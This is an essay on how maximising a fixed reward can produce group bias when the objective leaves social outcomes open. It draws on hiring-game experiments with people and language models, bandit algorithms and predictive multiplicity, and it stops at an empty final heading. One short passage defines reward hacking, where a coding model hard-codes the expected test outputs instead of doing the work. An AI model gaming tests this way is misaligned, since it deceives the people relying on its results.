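# Reward maximisation as a source of bias: clear objectives that leave the social question open

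## What it means for a clear objective to leave the social question open

Reward maximisation means looking for the actions that score highest under a fixed rule that turns each outcome into a number. A person, a company or a piece of software can do this. Much of modern artificial intelligence works this way, and so do sales commissions. The rule can be exact and still not settle which of several social outcomes is right. Then the search for a high score can lead to unequal or inaccurate treatment of groups of people, even though nobody asked for it.

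A hiring game illustrates the difficulty. The mayor of a fictional city asks an outside adviser to help fill jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. In each of 40 rounds, four people apply for one vacancy, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki). The adviser picks one applicant and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. The adviser is told to make as many successful hires as possible. Psychologists first ran the game with people, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

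The instruction is clear, since a successful hire counts as 1, a failed hire as 0, and anyone can add up the total. The adviser does not know that every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job. The expected total is therefore 40 × 0.9 = 36 successful hires, whatever the adviser does. The average score is 36 both in a city where Tufas hold all the doctors' posts and Wekis hold all the janitors' posts, and in a city where each group has a quarter of every kind of job. Most people would see a large difference between those two cities, but the score does not measure it.

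### Objective, reward, optimiser

The *objective* is the rule that scores outcomes, and the system's job is to maximise it. The *reward* is the number that the rule assigns to one outcome, here 1 or 0. An *optimiser* is any person, algorithm or model that chooses actions to raise its expected reward, meaning its average reward given what it knows. A better optimiser gets more reward from the same information, but it need not ever reach the maximum. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto on this point, from their textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. They say that the learner is always trying to increase its reward, and that "maximise" means no more than that.

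Expressing a goal as a single number assumes something about the goal. Researchers in the field often work from the "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward can express any goal or purpose. Abel and colleagues describe a later mathematical result showing that this is true only of goals that meet five conditions. One of them, completeness, requires that for every pair of outcomes, either one is better or the two are equally good. Some pairs may not be comparable in this way. Philosophers have long doubted, for instance, that anyone can weigh happiness against justice on a common scale. A single number cannot represent two outcomes as incomparable, so any such pair ends up ranked or tied.

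The two cities' tie at 36 could mean that the mayor has thought about who gets which job and does not mind, or equally that nobody put the matter into the rule, since the score is the same in both cases.

### Three complaints under one word

*Bias* here means treating groups unequally, or believing them to differ, without a difference that warrants it. Definitions vary. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) quotes a well-known one from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum (1996), who called computer systems biased when they "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Most disagreement under that definition is about what counts as unfair. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) ties social bias to historical and structural differences in power. Tufas and Wekis have no history, so on a strict reading of that definition an adviser could exclude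 all Wekis from medicine without showing social bias. That seems too narrow here, so the separate complaints people have in mind when they use the word need a closer look.

One complaint is that resources, opportunities or services are distributed inequitably, which *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) calls "allocational harm", giving loans and jobs as examples. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 4 million applications that an AI tool had screened in real hiring, and found that for many job postings the tool recommended white candidates at higher rates than Black and Asian candidates.

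People also complain about false beliefs about a group. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) defines inaccurate stereotypes as perceived differences among groups that do not actually differ. An adviser who finishes the game convinced that Wekis are incompetent has acquired such a stereotype.

The remaining complaint is that people make arbitrary choices and report them as findings. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, gives the example of an AI system that calculates a car-free bicycle city as "optimal", and asks why anyone should find this more objective than a politician saying the same. Someone had to decide beforehand how much parking, cyclists' safety and long-term health should count, and that decision is then presented as a calculated result.

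Each of these complaints can arise without the others. If the adviser draws lots to give each group its own profession, the allocation is unequal but the adviser believes nothing false. If the adviser hires evenly while privately thinking Wekis are slow, the belief is false but the allocation is not yet unequal. The adviser could also spread the jobs evenly and claim that the data had shown this to be the best way to get successful hires. That would still present a choice as a finding, since every other allocation does just as well. In practice, the problems tend to occur together. Wu and colleagues argue that unequal allocations lead to distorted pictures of the groups, which then make the allocations look justified.

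### What a check can settle

*Ground truth* is the fact used to check an answer or a decision. In some domains a computer does the checking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step, and programming, where unit tests run the code on set inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Developers can train a model directly on such checks. The checker returns 1 if the model's answer passes and 0 if it fails, and training raises the expected value of that number, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour.

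A hire in the hiring game can be checked just as a proof can, since it either succeeds or fails and the adviser sees which. The two differ in how much of the question the check settles. Once a checker passes an argument, someone who wants to know whether it proves the theorem has the whole answer. Other valid proofs may exist, but choosing among them wrongs nobody. The adviser's check shows only whether a hire succeeded, while the city is also affected by who gets which job.

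Even in checkable domains, a program can pass its tests and still be wrong because the tests missed something. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that automatic checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, and that subjective tasks still need human judgement. For the same piece of code, a test can check whether it sorts a list correctly but not whether its documentation is pleasant to read.

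### Four ways the question stays open

Sometimes several outcomes score the same on an objective. Suppose a parent divides a cake between two children and follows one rule, that all of the cake must be given out. An even split satisfies the rule, and so does giving the whole cake to the older child. Economists call both divisions Pareto optima, because neither child can get more unless the other gets less. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) point out in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that there are generally many Pareto optima. Choosing among them is the question of fairness, and neither the rule nor any further fact about the cake can settle it.

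In other cases the question has a factual answer, but the decision-maker learns it only for the people they choose, which is called *selective feedback*. A landlord who turns away everyone without a rental history never finds out which of them would have paid the rent, and so has no records that could be used to correct a mistaken view of them. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on managers who avoid unconventional candidates and keep their incorrect beliefs for the same reason. More evidence would settle the question, but getting it means taking a chance on people who currently seem less promising.

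People may also disagree about the answer itself. Two colleagues can hear the same joke correctly and disagree about whether it is offensive. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the rating of AI output. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on the cultural context, and readers can reasonably differ over whether a long answer is helpful. If a form offers only "yes" and "no", a rater who finds both reasonable has to pick one, and nobody reading the record afterwards can tell that forced pick from a firm opinion. Asking more raters would measure the disagreement more precisely but would not resolve it.

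Finally, people may disagree about how well the measured quantity represents the goal. A school rewards its teachers for exam results because it can count them, while parents disagree about how far exams are the point of school. In Rehak's example from policing, software that forecasts crime from the types and locations of past crimes produces one map of hot spots. If its makers also include the value of the damage, the main business and financial districts become the hot spots. Both maps are calculated correctly, so which one the police should follow depends on what the city wants them to prevent, and people in different parts of the city may well disagree about that.

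Real situations often mix these. The hiring game combines a tie with selective feedback. All the allocations are equally good, but the adviser has no easy way to discover this because results are visible only for the people hired.

### Two neighbouring problems

Much of the research on bias in language models concerns bias copied from human writing. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found that models trained further on Twitter posts by American political partisans took on the biases in those posts. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that ChatGPT-4o and Qwen leaned towards whatever other people had reportedly done, even when the reports clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. They warn that scientific papers on human bias may, in the same way, lead models to reproduce the biases the papers describe.

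The groups in the hiring game are invented, so the training text should contain no opinions about them. Their names could still carry faint associations, so Wu and colleagues tested for this by comparing repeated runs. If the models had started with a fixed prejudice, the same group should have ended up in the same jobs each time. Instead, the pattern mostly changed from run to run, much as it did with human players, which suggests that it formed during play. Removing prejudices from the training data might not prevent this.

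The other related problem is *reward hacking*, where a system exploits a gap between the written reward and what its designer intended. A coding model rewarded for passing tests might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without doing the work. A designer who sees this will object immediately. The adviser who makes every doctor a Tufa has exploited no such gap. The mayor wanted successful hires and got them, and may never have intended anything about the groups.

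Reward hacking and an open social question are harder to tell apart when the objective is a stand-in measure, such as school marks. A teacher who raises marks by leaking the exam paper is reward hacking if everybody agrees what the school is for, but if the parents disagree about that, there is no single intention that the marks fail to capture.

### The claim under examination

Wu and colleagues argue that as language models get better at optimising towards whatever objective they receive, defining that objective carefully becomes essential. They suggest that AI systems may succeed where the ground truth is clear. In social domains, where "truth is often indeterminate", they recommend exploring the candidates thoroughly before settling on an outcome that merely seems best. They base this on their experiment, in which newer and larger models sorted the groups more sharply than their predecessors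 did, and on an older argument that stronger optimisers need better goals.

We can call an objective *socially indeterminate* when it scores every outcome exactly but does not settle which of several social outcomes is right. This is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. The closest established usage is probably from Guerdan et al., who call a rating task "indeterminate" when it has more than one correct rating. Their definition covers the examples of the colleagues and the joke, but not the landlord, whose question has a definite answer that the landlord never sees.

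The word "indeterminate" doesn't quite fit the hiring experiment, because the truth about the groups is determinate there. The experimenters set every success rate at 90%, and an adviser who tried all four groups often enough could work out that they were about equal. That would still leave open who should get which job, and the adviser would have to choose.

The claim's two pieces of advice, to explore more and to define the objective carefully, may not apply equally widely. Exploring more remedies ignorance, so it suits the landlord and the adviser, but it seems to offer little to the parent with the cake or to a city arguing over crime maps. Defining the objective carefully could help in all of these cases, but only once somebody has decided what it should contain. Rehak argues that in social matters this requires negotiation beforehand, which is a political process. The decision can also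 involve a trade-off. Wu and colleagues note that if groups do differ in their success rates, because of education for example, an objective that enforces diversity can reduce the number of successful hires.

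## Objectives that score several social outcomes equally

The 40 vacancies in the hiring game fall evenly into four classes of job, ten in each, with doctors in one class and janitors in another. However the adviser divides them among the groups, the expected score stays at 36. If the groups end up with n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ posts, it is

0.9n₁ + 0.9n₂ + 0.9n₃ + 0.9n₄ = 0.9 × (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄) = 0.9 × 40 = 36.

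The reward depends only on the sum of the four numbers, so a city where each group has its own class of job scores the same as one where all four groups share every class.

The cities are also equally risky. Whatever rule the adviser follows, each hire independently has a 90% chance of success, so the distribution of possible totals is the same, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 1.9. Even a mayor who worried about a bad year would have no reason to prefer one city. Scores in a single play will usually differ, but luck alone produces a gap of at least four, such as 38 for a segregated city and 34 for a mixed one, in roughly one pair of games out of five.

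### What settles a tie

Something still has to pick an applicant in each round, and it may be a tie-breaking rule that nobody thought about. The instructions that Wu and colleagues gave to language models always list the applicants in the order Tufa, Aima, Reku, Weki. A program that returns the first of four equal scores, as standard functions commonly do, would hire 40 Tufas. If the programmer had sorted the names alphabetically, it would hire 40 Aimas. A program that broke ties at random would produce a mixed city, and one that repeated its last choice for each class of job would probably produce a segregated one, though all of these programs have the same expected score of 36.

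Most serious methods learn from results. Statisticians call the adviser's task a *bandit problem*, meaning that the adviser repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and sees only the chosen option's result. They usually judge a method by its *regret*, the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. When all the options are equally good, every method has zero regret, so regret can't be used to predict how a method will divide its choices among them.

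Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, worked out how two popular methods divide their picks between equally good options. They also simulated each method 20,000 times, with 10,000 picks between two identical options in each run. The upper-confidence method (UCB) split its picks almost evenly in most runs. Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far, could do anything from almost never choosing the first option to almost always choosing it.

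UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average result and picks the option with the highest total. In the standard version the bonus is √(2 log t / n), where t counts all the picks so far and n counts the picks of that option. Suppose two options have both averaged 0.9 after 40 picks, one tried 30 times and the other ten. The first has a bonus of 0.50 and the second a bonus of 0.86, so UCB picks the second. This repeated correction evens out how often the options are picked. Kalvit and Zeevi proved that with K equally good options, each option's share of the picks approaches 1/K, provided the bonus is large enough. The shares converge very slowly, which they suspect misled earlier researchers into conjecturing that the shares never settle.

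Thompson sampling has no such bonus, and its choices depend on whether the options mostly succeed or mostly fail. Kalvit and Zeevi solved the two extreme cases exactly. Suppose the method has chosen option A a times and option B b times. If every try succeeds, it chooses A next with probability (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). If every try fails, the probability is (b + 1)/(a + b + 2).

| Picks so far (A, B) | Chance of A next if every try succeeds | Chance of A next if every try fails |
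|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3, 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 9, 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

Nine successes in nine tries are better evidence of a high success rate than one success in one try, so the option with more tries looks better and attracts even more tries. A long record of failures instead makes the less-tried option look better, so the two options' shares of tries even out.

In the all-success case, the first two picks are both A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. They are both B with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The pattern continues, so after 40 picks every count for A from 0 to 40 is equally likely. In 22 of these 41 cases, or 54% of the time, one option has at least 30 of the 40 picks. Tossing a fair coin for each pick would give such a lopsided result about 0.2% of the time.

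The hiring game, with its 90% success rate, is fairly close to this extreme. The same calculation applies to four groups if the adviser keeps a separate record for each class of job. If every hire succeeded, one group would take six or more of the ten posts in the doctors' class about 49% of the time, compared with 8% if the adviser drew lots. Hiring in each of the other classes would develop independently, quite possibly favouring other groups, and the resulting city could look planned.

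Later work suggests that the extreme cases are not misleading. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, gave a full account of the method with normally distributed beliefs. An option's share becomes predictable in the long run only if the option is inferior or is the single best. If several options tie for best, their shares stay random. Simulations in *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) show the same contrast. Over 10,000 runs with two identical options, the first option's share looked roughly uniform between 0 and 1, but it settled when the options differed.

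Not all upper-confidence methods split their picks evenly among equally good options. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, studied existing variants of UCB tuned for the best possible worst-case regret. These variants reduce the bonus for options they have already tried often. When the options are identical, they lose the even split that plain UCB guarantees. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, proved that Thompson sampling will share its picks evenly among the best options if its designer adds a bonus or widens the random draws. Either change slightly increases regret when some options are worse. A designer who considers only regret can therefore determine, without noticing, how evenly a platform treats equally good workers.

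### Permission is not a cause

An objective that scores several social outcomes equally allows segregation, but the results above suggest that some further mechanism has to produce it, because the objective was the same throughout and the outcome changed with the method. Bai et al. found this too in simulated 40-round games with four groups that all rewarded the player 90% of the time. Thompson sampling concentrated on one group, while choosing at random spread the interactions evenly.

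Two of Wu and colleagues' checks on language models fit this view. In one, they gave the models a single vacancy at a time, with no earlier results to learn from, and pooled 400 such choices for each model. As in the full game, the objective favoured no group for any job. They measured sorting with the stratification index, which runs from 0 bits when groups are spread evenly across jobs to 2 bits when each group occupies one class of job. The pooled scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, whereas the frontier models averaged 1.39 in the full game. Wu and colleagues take the low scores to mean that the models began with no systematic association between groups and jobs. This seems a little too strong for Claude Sonnet 4's score, the highest, since chance alone should produce an index of only about 0.02 over 400 choices. The index would also fail to detect a model that always favoured the first name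 on the list, because it measures only whether different groups go to different jobs. Still, most of the sorting clearly appeared after the feedback began.

In the other check, they lowered every applicant's chance of success to 0.1. The expected total is then 4 in every city, which is still an exact tie, but the models generally sorted the groups less. One would expect this from the right-hand column of the table, though language models may not be doing anything like Thompson sampling.

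The objective scores the outcomes equally given the true success rates, but the adviser does not know those rates. Once a Tufa doctor has succeeded, the evidence slightly favours Tufas, so an adviser who maximises expected reward has a reason to hire another. Sorting the groups does not reduce the reward, because their success rates are equal, and the adviser is drawn to sort them because it does not know this.

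### Equally accurate models that reject different people

Many organisations train a model on past cases and use it to score new ones, rather than learning one decision at a time. The tie can then be between models. Suppose two models each judge 90 of 100 applicants correctly. If they make the same ten mistakes, it does not matter which one the employer uses. But if none of their mistakes overlap, they disagree about 20 people, each of whom is hired or rejected according to which model the employer happened to pick. Researchers call this disagreement *predictive multiplicity*, and they call a collection of models that perform about equally well a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

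A model usually counts as performing "about equally well" if its error rate is within a small margin of a reference model's. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that the right margin depends on the application, so someone has to decide how large a difference in accuracy to ignore before counting the models that tie.

Sets of near-optimal models can be very large. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) takes a set of roughly 2 million decision trees as its benchmark, and finds that a small but varied sample of models estimates the amount of disagreement nearly as well as the full set. We can learn little from the number of models alone about what happens to people, since a million models may all reject the same applicants. For this reason, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon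 Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures the number of near-optimal models separately from how much their predictions differ.

Prison staff in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help judge whether an inmate will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) compiled records of about 17,500 releases and used them to build 78 alternative models of similar accuracy. The models weighed the facts about an inmate quite differently, but two picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the cut-off between the two possible predictions.

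This is good evidence that having many equally accurate models need not make predictions widely arbitrary, but predictions for the remaining 30% did depend on the choice of model. The figures may also understate how much such models generally disagree, because Singh and Castillo admitted only models that met extra conditions, such as similar error rates across groups. They note that earlier studies with looser conditions often found substantial disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions varied most near the cut-off and disproportionately for people from minority groups.

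### Whether the fairer option is free

It is arguably an advantage when several outcomes score the same, because the mayor can ask for a mixed city and still expect 36 successful hires. Black, Raghavan and Barocas made a similar point about prediction models in 2022. Among many equally accurate models, some may treat groups more equally. This matters in American discrimination law because an employer can defend a model with unequal effects as a business necessity, but may still be liable if someone shows that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose.

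The reply seems right, though limited in scope. When there is a tie, nobody can defend a segregated outcome by saying that the objective required it. Singh and Castillo provide some practical support. Among models within 1% of the best training score, they found one whose error rates differed by at most 5 percentage points between any two groups when tested on later releases. The largest difference for the tool in use was 15 points. Most of that reduction came from building new models on better data, though, since the ones they had fitted for accuracy alone already averaged about 6.

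The fairer option can be hard to find. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted possible selections of people instead of models. There are more than 3.2 million ways to choose ten people from 25 who are all qualified, and all are equally good if only qualification counts. They then simulated a hospital with places for 250 of 1,000 patients. About a third of the patients were qualified because they would have several chronic illnesses in the coming year. Depending on the method, the researchers found between 959 and 1,674 near-equal models, but many of these made the same selections. One method's 999 models produced an average of only 54 different selections, and between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients were not selected by any model.

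Fairer selections with the same number of qualified patients existed. In the least discriminatory selection that the models produced, the Black patients had 12% to 19% more active chronic illnesses than the White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. Jain and colleagues could construct an equally useful selection without that gap, but they did so knowing which patients would turn out to be ill. The hospital has to choose before it knows this, and many of the fairer selections would have looked worse on its own predictions. To reach them, a decision-maker would need better information or would have to be willing to choose partly at random near the cut-off.

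A second problem is that "fairer" can mean several things, and the tied objective gives no basis for choosing among them. The mayor might want equal numbers from each group in every job, numbers in proportion to the population, or an equal chance for each applicant. These definitions can lead to different cities, all with an expected score of 36.

### When ties are realistic

Exact ties are easy to arrange in an experiment but rare elsewhere. They are most plausible when the score is coarse. An employer who records only whether each applicant meets the requirements will often have more qualified applicants than posts, all of whom tie. Kalvit and Zeevi mention online platforms that assign similar tasks to similar workers, and trials of two vaccines that work about equally well. If the score is a finely graded prediction, two applicants will almost never get the same score, although the difference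 between their scores may mean very little.

Near-ties are much more common than exact ties, and they behave much like them over a limited number of choices. Telling apart two options whose success rates differ by Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² tries, which is about 400 for a gap of 5 percentage points and about 10,000 for a gap of 1 point. Kalvit and Zeevi found that UCB still splits its picks about evenly when the gap is much smaller than √(log n / n), where n is the total number of picks. With 10,000 picks, this threshold is about 3 percentage points.

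In a near-tie, hiring only from the best group still scores highest on average, but hiring evenly may score only slightly lower. Suppose Tufas succeed 91% of the time and the other three groups 90%. Over 40 rounds, hiring equally from all four groups gives an expected 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 fewer successful hires than hiring only Tufas, while luck alone typically moves the total by about 1.9. If the gap were 20 points, the same policy would give an expected six fewer successful hires, and the mayor would have a real trade-off to consider. The adviser starts the game without knowing which situation holds, and can find out only by hiring people.

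## How learning from one's own choices turns chance into stereotype

Selective feedback corrects some mistakes but not others. An adviser who expects too much of Tufas will hire them, see more failures than expected and revise that opinion. An adviser who expects too little of Wekis won't hire them, and so won't see any results that could correct the low opinion.

The remedy is to hire some Wekis anyway. Researchers call this *exploration*, trying an option to learn about it, as opposed to *exploitation*, repeating the option that looks best so far. If Tufas have succeeded nine times out of ten, exploring by hiring an unknown Weki seems risky at the time. The information gained can improve only later hires, so it has no use in the fortieth and last round.

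### Thompson sampling, one hire at a time

Bai et al. (2022) used Thompson sampling to show how a sensible balance between exploration and exploitation can still end in a false belief. The method represents each group's estimated success rate as a beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b). Every group starts at Beta(1, 1), which is flat, so all success rates are equally likely and the mean is 0.5. Each success with a group adds one to its a, and each failure adds one to its b. To make a choice, the method draws one value at random from each group's curve and picks the group with the highest draw.

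Suppose the first pick happens to be a Tufa. The table shows what follows while the other three groups remain untried.

| Tufa hires so far | Estimate for Tufas | Chance that the next hire is a Tufa | Estimate for each other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 success | 0.67 | 40% | 0.50 |
| 2 successes | 0.75 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 9 successes | 0.91 | 77% | 0.50 |
| 1 failure | 0.33 | 10% | 0.50 |

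Since 90% of hires succeed, most games begin with a rising estimate, as in this table. The Tufas' successes don't change the estimates for the other groups, which can rise only when the method tries those groups. It does so less and less often.

In the 50 games that Bai et al. simulated with equal groups, the typical player came to rate one group above the rest, and which group depended on luck in the first few rounds. When the researchers replaced Thompson sampling with random picks, the estimates for all four groups became more accurate. Thompson sampling found the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately when the groups did differ, with success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. In another variant, one group began with a good reputation, at Beta(10, 1), and the players settled on it sooner.

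The false beliefs don't seem to come from a flaw in Thompson sampling. Its guarantees apply to games that go on indefinitely, but a 40-round game has an exact best strategy, which a computer can find by working backwards from the last round. Bai et al. report that this strategy gives results consistent with those from Thompson sampling.

### An adviser who never explores

A simpler, purely greedy adviser always hires from the group with the highest current estimate. Its first hire is a Tufa, who succeeds. After S successes and F failures among Tufas, their estimate is (S + 1)/(S + F + 2), which is above 0.5 exactly when S is larger than F. The adviser therefore keeps hiring Tufas at least until their failures equal their successes.

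The successes start one ahead. Each new hire widens the lead by one with probability 0.9 and narrows it by one with probability 0.1. Let q be the chance that the lead ever falls by one. Either the next hire fails, or it succeeds and the lead must then fall by one twice:

q = 0.1 + 0.9q².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/9. Because the lead tends to grow, the right one is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. So after a successful first hire, the adviser keeps hiring Tufas for ever with probability at least 8/9. The probability may be higher because failures that catch up only bring the Tufas level with the other groups at 0.5, and the adviser may stay with them even then. The first hire succeeds 90% of the time, so at least 0.9 × 8/9 = 80% of greedy advisers never hire from a second group. They learn the Tufas' success rate accurately, but their estimate for every other group stays at 0.5 when the true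 rate is 0.9.

By the same calculation, if the familiar group's success rate is 0.6, the adviser has at least a 1/3 chance of staying with it for ever after a first success. If the rate is 0.5 or less, the number of failures is certain to catch up with the number of successes eventually. Lock-in therefore requires the familiar group to do better than the adviser expects of untried groups. An adviser who began by expecting a 95% success rate from every group would usually leave the Tufas at their first failure, and given enough rounds would try all four groups.

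The greedy adviser loses nothing when the groups are equal, but it can lose successful hires when they differ. Suppose Tufas succeed 60% of the time and everyone else 90%. An adviser whose first Tufa succeeds still has at least a one-in-three chance of hiring only Tufas from then on, which means an average of 0.3 fewer successful hires per round.

### What people did

To see whether people behave like the simulated players, Bai et al. built an online game in which participants started a small business in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, they worked with someone from one of the four groups, and a helpful partner earned them a point, worth one cent. This version had no jobs to fill. Afterwards, participants estimated how many times out of 100 working with a member of each group would earn a point.

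The first experiment had 399 participants in eight conditions. Some participants chose their own partners, while others met ten people from each group in random order. Either every group was 90% helpful or the groups differed as in the simulations. Half the participants also read beforehand that one group was warmer and more competent than the rest.

The main comparison was between 55 people who chose their partners and 45 who met partners at random. None had advance information, and every group's true rate was 90 out of 100. The choosers worked with their top group 22 times on average, and with the others ten, seven and five times. They estimated the groups' rates, from best to worst, at 86, 67, 57 and 42. Those who met partners at random estimated 93, 88, 83 and 76.

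Sorting anyone's estimates from best to worst produces some gap, so the relevant comparison is between participants who chose their partners and those who met them at random. Bai et al. calculated the standard deviation of each participant's four estimates, which averaged 18.0 points among the choosers and 6.6 among the others. These averages were more than one standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 1.14). By a rough calculation, luck alone would produce a spread of seven or eight points among groups met ten times each, so the people who met partners at random saw about as much difference as they had experienced. When the groups really differed, choosers mostly found the best one and judged the rates more accurately. Reading about a superior group beforehand made people see even larger differences between equal groups.

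Choosing one's partners, though, gives people both a lopsided sample and a sense of control. The second experiment, with 2,005 participants, separated these two effects. Some participants chose their own partners, while others only watched a replay of a chooser's game, either exactly as it had happened or with the results in shuffled order.

| Condition | Average spread of estimates, in points | Cohen's d against random partners |
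|---|---|---|
| Chose for themselves | 12.9 | 0.43 |
| Watched a chooser's exact game | 14.3 | 0.55 |
| Watched it with the results shuffled | 12.8 | 0.43 |
| Met partners at random | 8.8 | – |

The watchers ended up at least as biased as the choosers, which Bai et al. had not predicted. The lopsided sample seems to produce the bias even without a sense of control. This is a little worrying, because it means someone can pick up a stereotype from another person's records without making any choices themselves. Shuffling the results reduced the spread slightly, as the researchers' model predicted, but most of the bias remained.

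The effect on beliefs was 0.43 in the second experiment, less than half as large as in the first. The second estimate is probably better, because the first experiment had only about 50 people per condition and was much less precise. The effect on choices was similar in both experiments, with a d of 1.15 in the first and 1.06 in the second.

### From jobs to warmth and competence

In this game a group can only look better or worse, but real stereotypes can mix good and bad traits. People may see one group as kind but incompetent and another as capable but cold. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, proposed that such patterns can develop when the choices involve different jobs. They used the hiring game that Wu and colleagues later gave to language models. An adviser who has seen a Reku do well as a custodian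 will tend to consider Rekus for dishwashing too, because the jobs seem alike. This leaves dissimilar jobs open for other groups.

The researchers first had 100 people rate 24 occupations and kept 20 that fell into four clear clusters. Doctors, for example, were rated as warm and competent, lawyers as competent but less warm, childcare aides as warm but less competent, and garbage collectors as neither warm nor competent. In the main experiment, 403 people either made 40 hiring decisions themselves or watched the mayor hire at random.

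Participants who made their own hiring decisions sorted the groups into different jobs much more than those who watched. Choice entropy, a measure of how evenly the hires are spread, averaged 2.17 for those who chose and 2.65 for those who watched, according to the study's supplement. Those who chose kept sorting the groups this way when the researchers asked them to recommend people from 100 new applicants per group. They also rated the groups further apart on five-point scales of warmth and competence, with an average dispersion of 1.86 against 1.53. One participant gave Aimas jobs like doctor, Tufas jobs like lawyer, Wekis jobs like childcare aide and Rekus jobs like garbage collector, and afterwards described each group as having the character of its jobs. Few stereotypes were this neat, and Bai and colleagues stress that participants varied a great deal.

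Wekis who work as childcare aides succeed nine times out of ten, so participants have rarely seen them fail. A participant who then calls them incompetent has inferred their character from the job that the participant gave them, a step that the greedy adviser's arithmetic doesn't include. Some of the ratings may be accurate, however. The gap between the two conditions was larger on a second pair of scales, which measured how economically successful each group seemed and how interested in helping others. Someone who has made all the Rekus garbage collectors is arguably right to say that Rekus in this city are not economically successful. The warmth and competence ratings are harder to defend in this way, and the effect on them was smaller.

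If people sort groups because exploring means giving up likely rewards, then changing how much they give up should change the sorting. Bai and colleagues tested this with 807 more people. In one condition, they lowered every group's success rate to 10%. In another, they made two of the four groups unavailable in 90% of the rounds, and in a third, they paid participants extra for variety. All three changes made the hires more varied and the impressions of the groups more alike. The low success rate had the largest effect on impressions, which fits the greedy calculation, since an adviser soon switches away from a group that mostly fails.

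### Whether these beliefs are mistakes

Each of the adviser's estimates follows from the evidence by the ordinary rules of probability, and the adviser earns as much as anyone could. One could therefore argue that the adviser has only saved effort, and that calling the result a bias is unfair.

I think the defence works only for the favoured group. Suppose the adviser has 27 successes from 30 Tufas and estimates their success rate at 28/32, or 0.875.

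That estimate is close to the truth, and the adviser's reward depends on it. The estimates for the other groups are far less accurate. A group that the adviser has tried twice, with two successes, has an estimate of 0.75, and an untried group has an estimate of 0.5. These estimates are also very uncertain. For an untried group, Beta(1, 1) treats every success rate as equally likely, so a careful adviser would say "I don't know about Wekis" rather than "Wekis are worse".

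A stereotype forms when someone remembers an estimate but forgets how uncertain it was. The 2022 experiments can't fully distinguish stereotypes from uncertain estimates, because participants had to give a single number for each group and couldn't answer "don't know". Some of the participants who put their least familiar group at 42 out of 100 may have been guessing.

A belief can also be good enough for one purpose and bad for another. If Wekis can at best match the Tufas, the adviser gains nothing by learning more about the Wekis, though the Wekis would gain jobs from it. If the adviser passes the estimates on to a friend who needs a childcare aide and can't find a Tufa, the friend may needlessly leave the post empty.

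The errors do not cancel out across many learners either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that repeating what has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and new ones. They called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too. They found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but also makes people more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

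Denrell applied the idea to people in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). We tend to avoid someone who made a bad first impression, so bad impressions last longer than good ones. People we keep meeting anyway, such as neighbours and colleagues, get the chance to correct a poor start. If most of them belong to our own group, we will end up with more negative impressions of outsiders, even if we began with no hostility. Denrell later proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains when people choose a disappointing option less often instead of avoiding it entirely. Most learners who apply the rules of probability correctly still underestimate the option's value.

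The hot-stove effect starts with a bad experience. In the hiring game, a good experience with somebody else was enough to start the bias, and the adviser may never have had a bad one with a Weki.

### A market that learns the wrong thing

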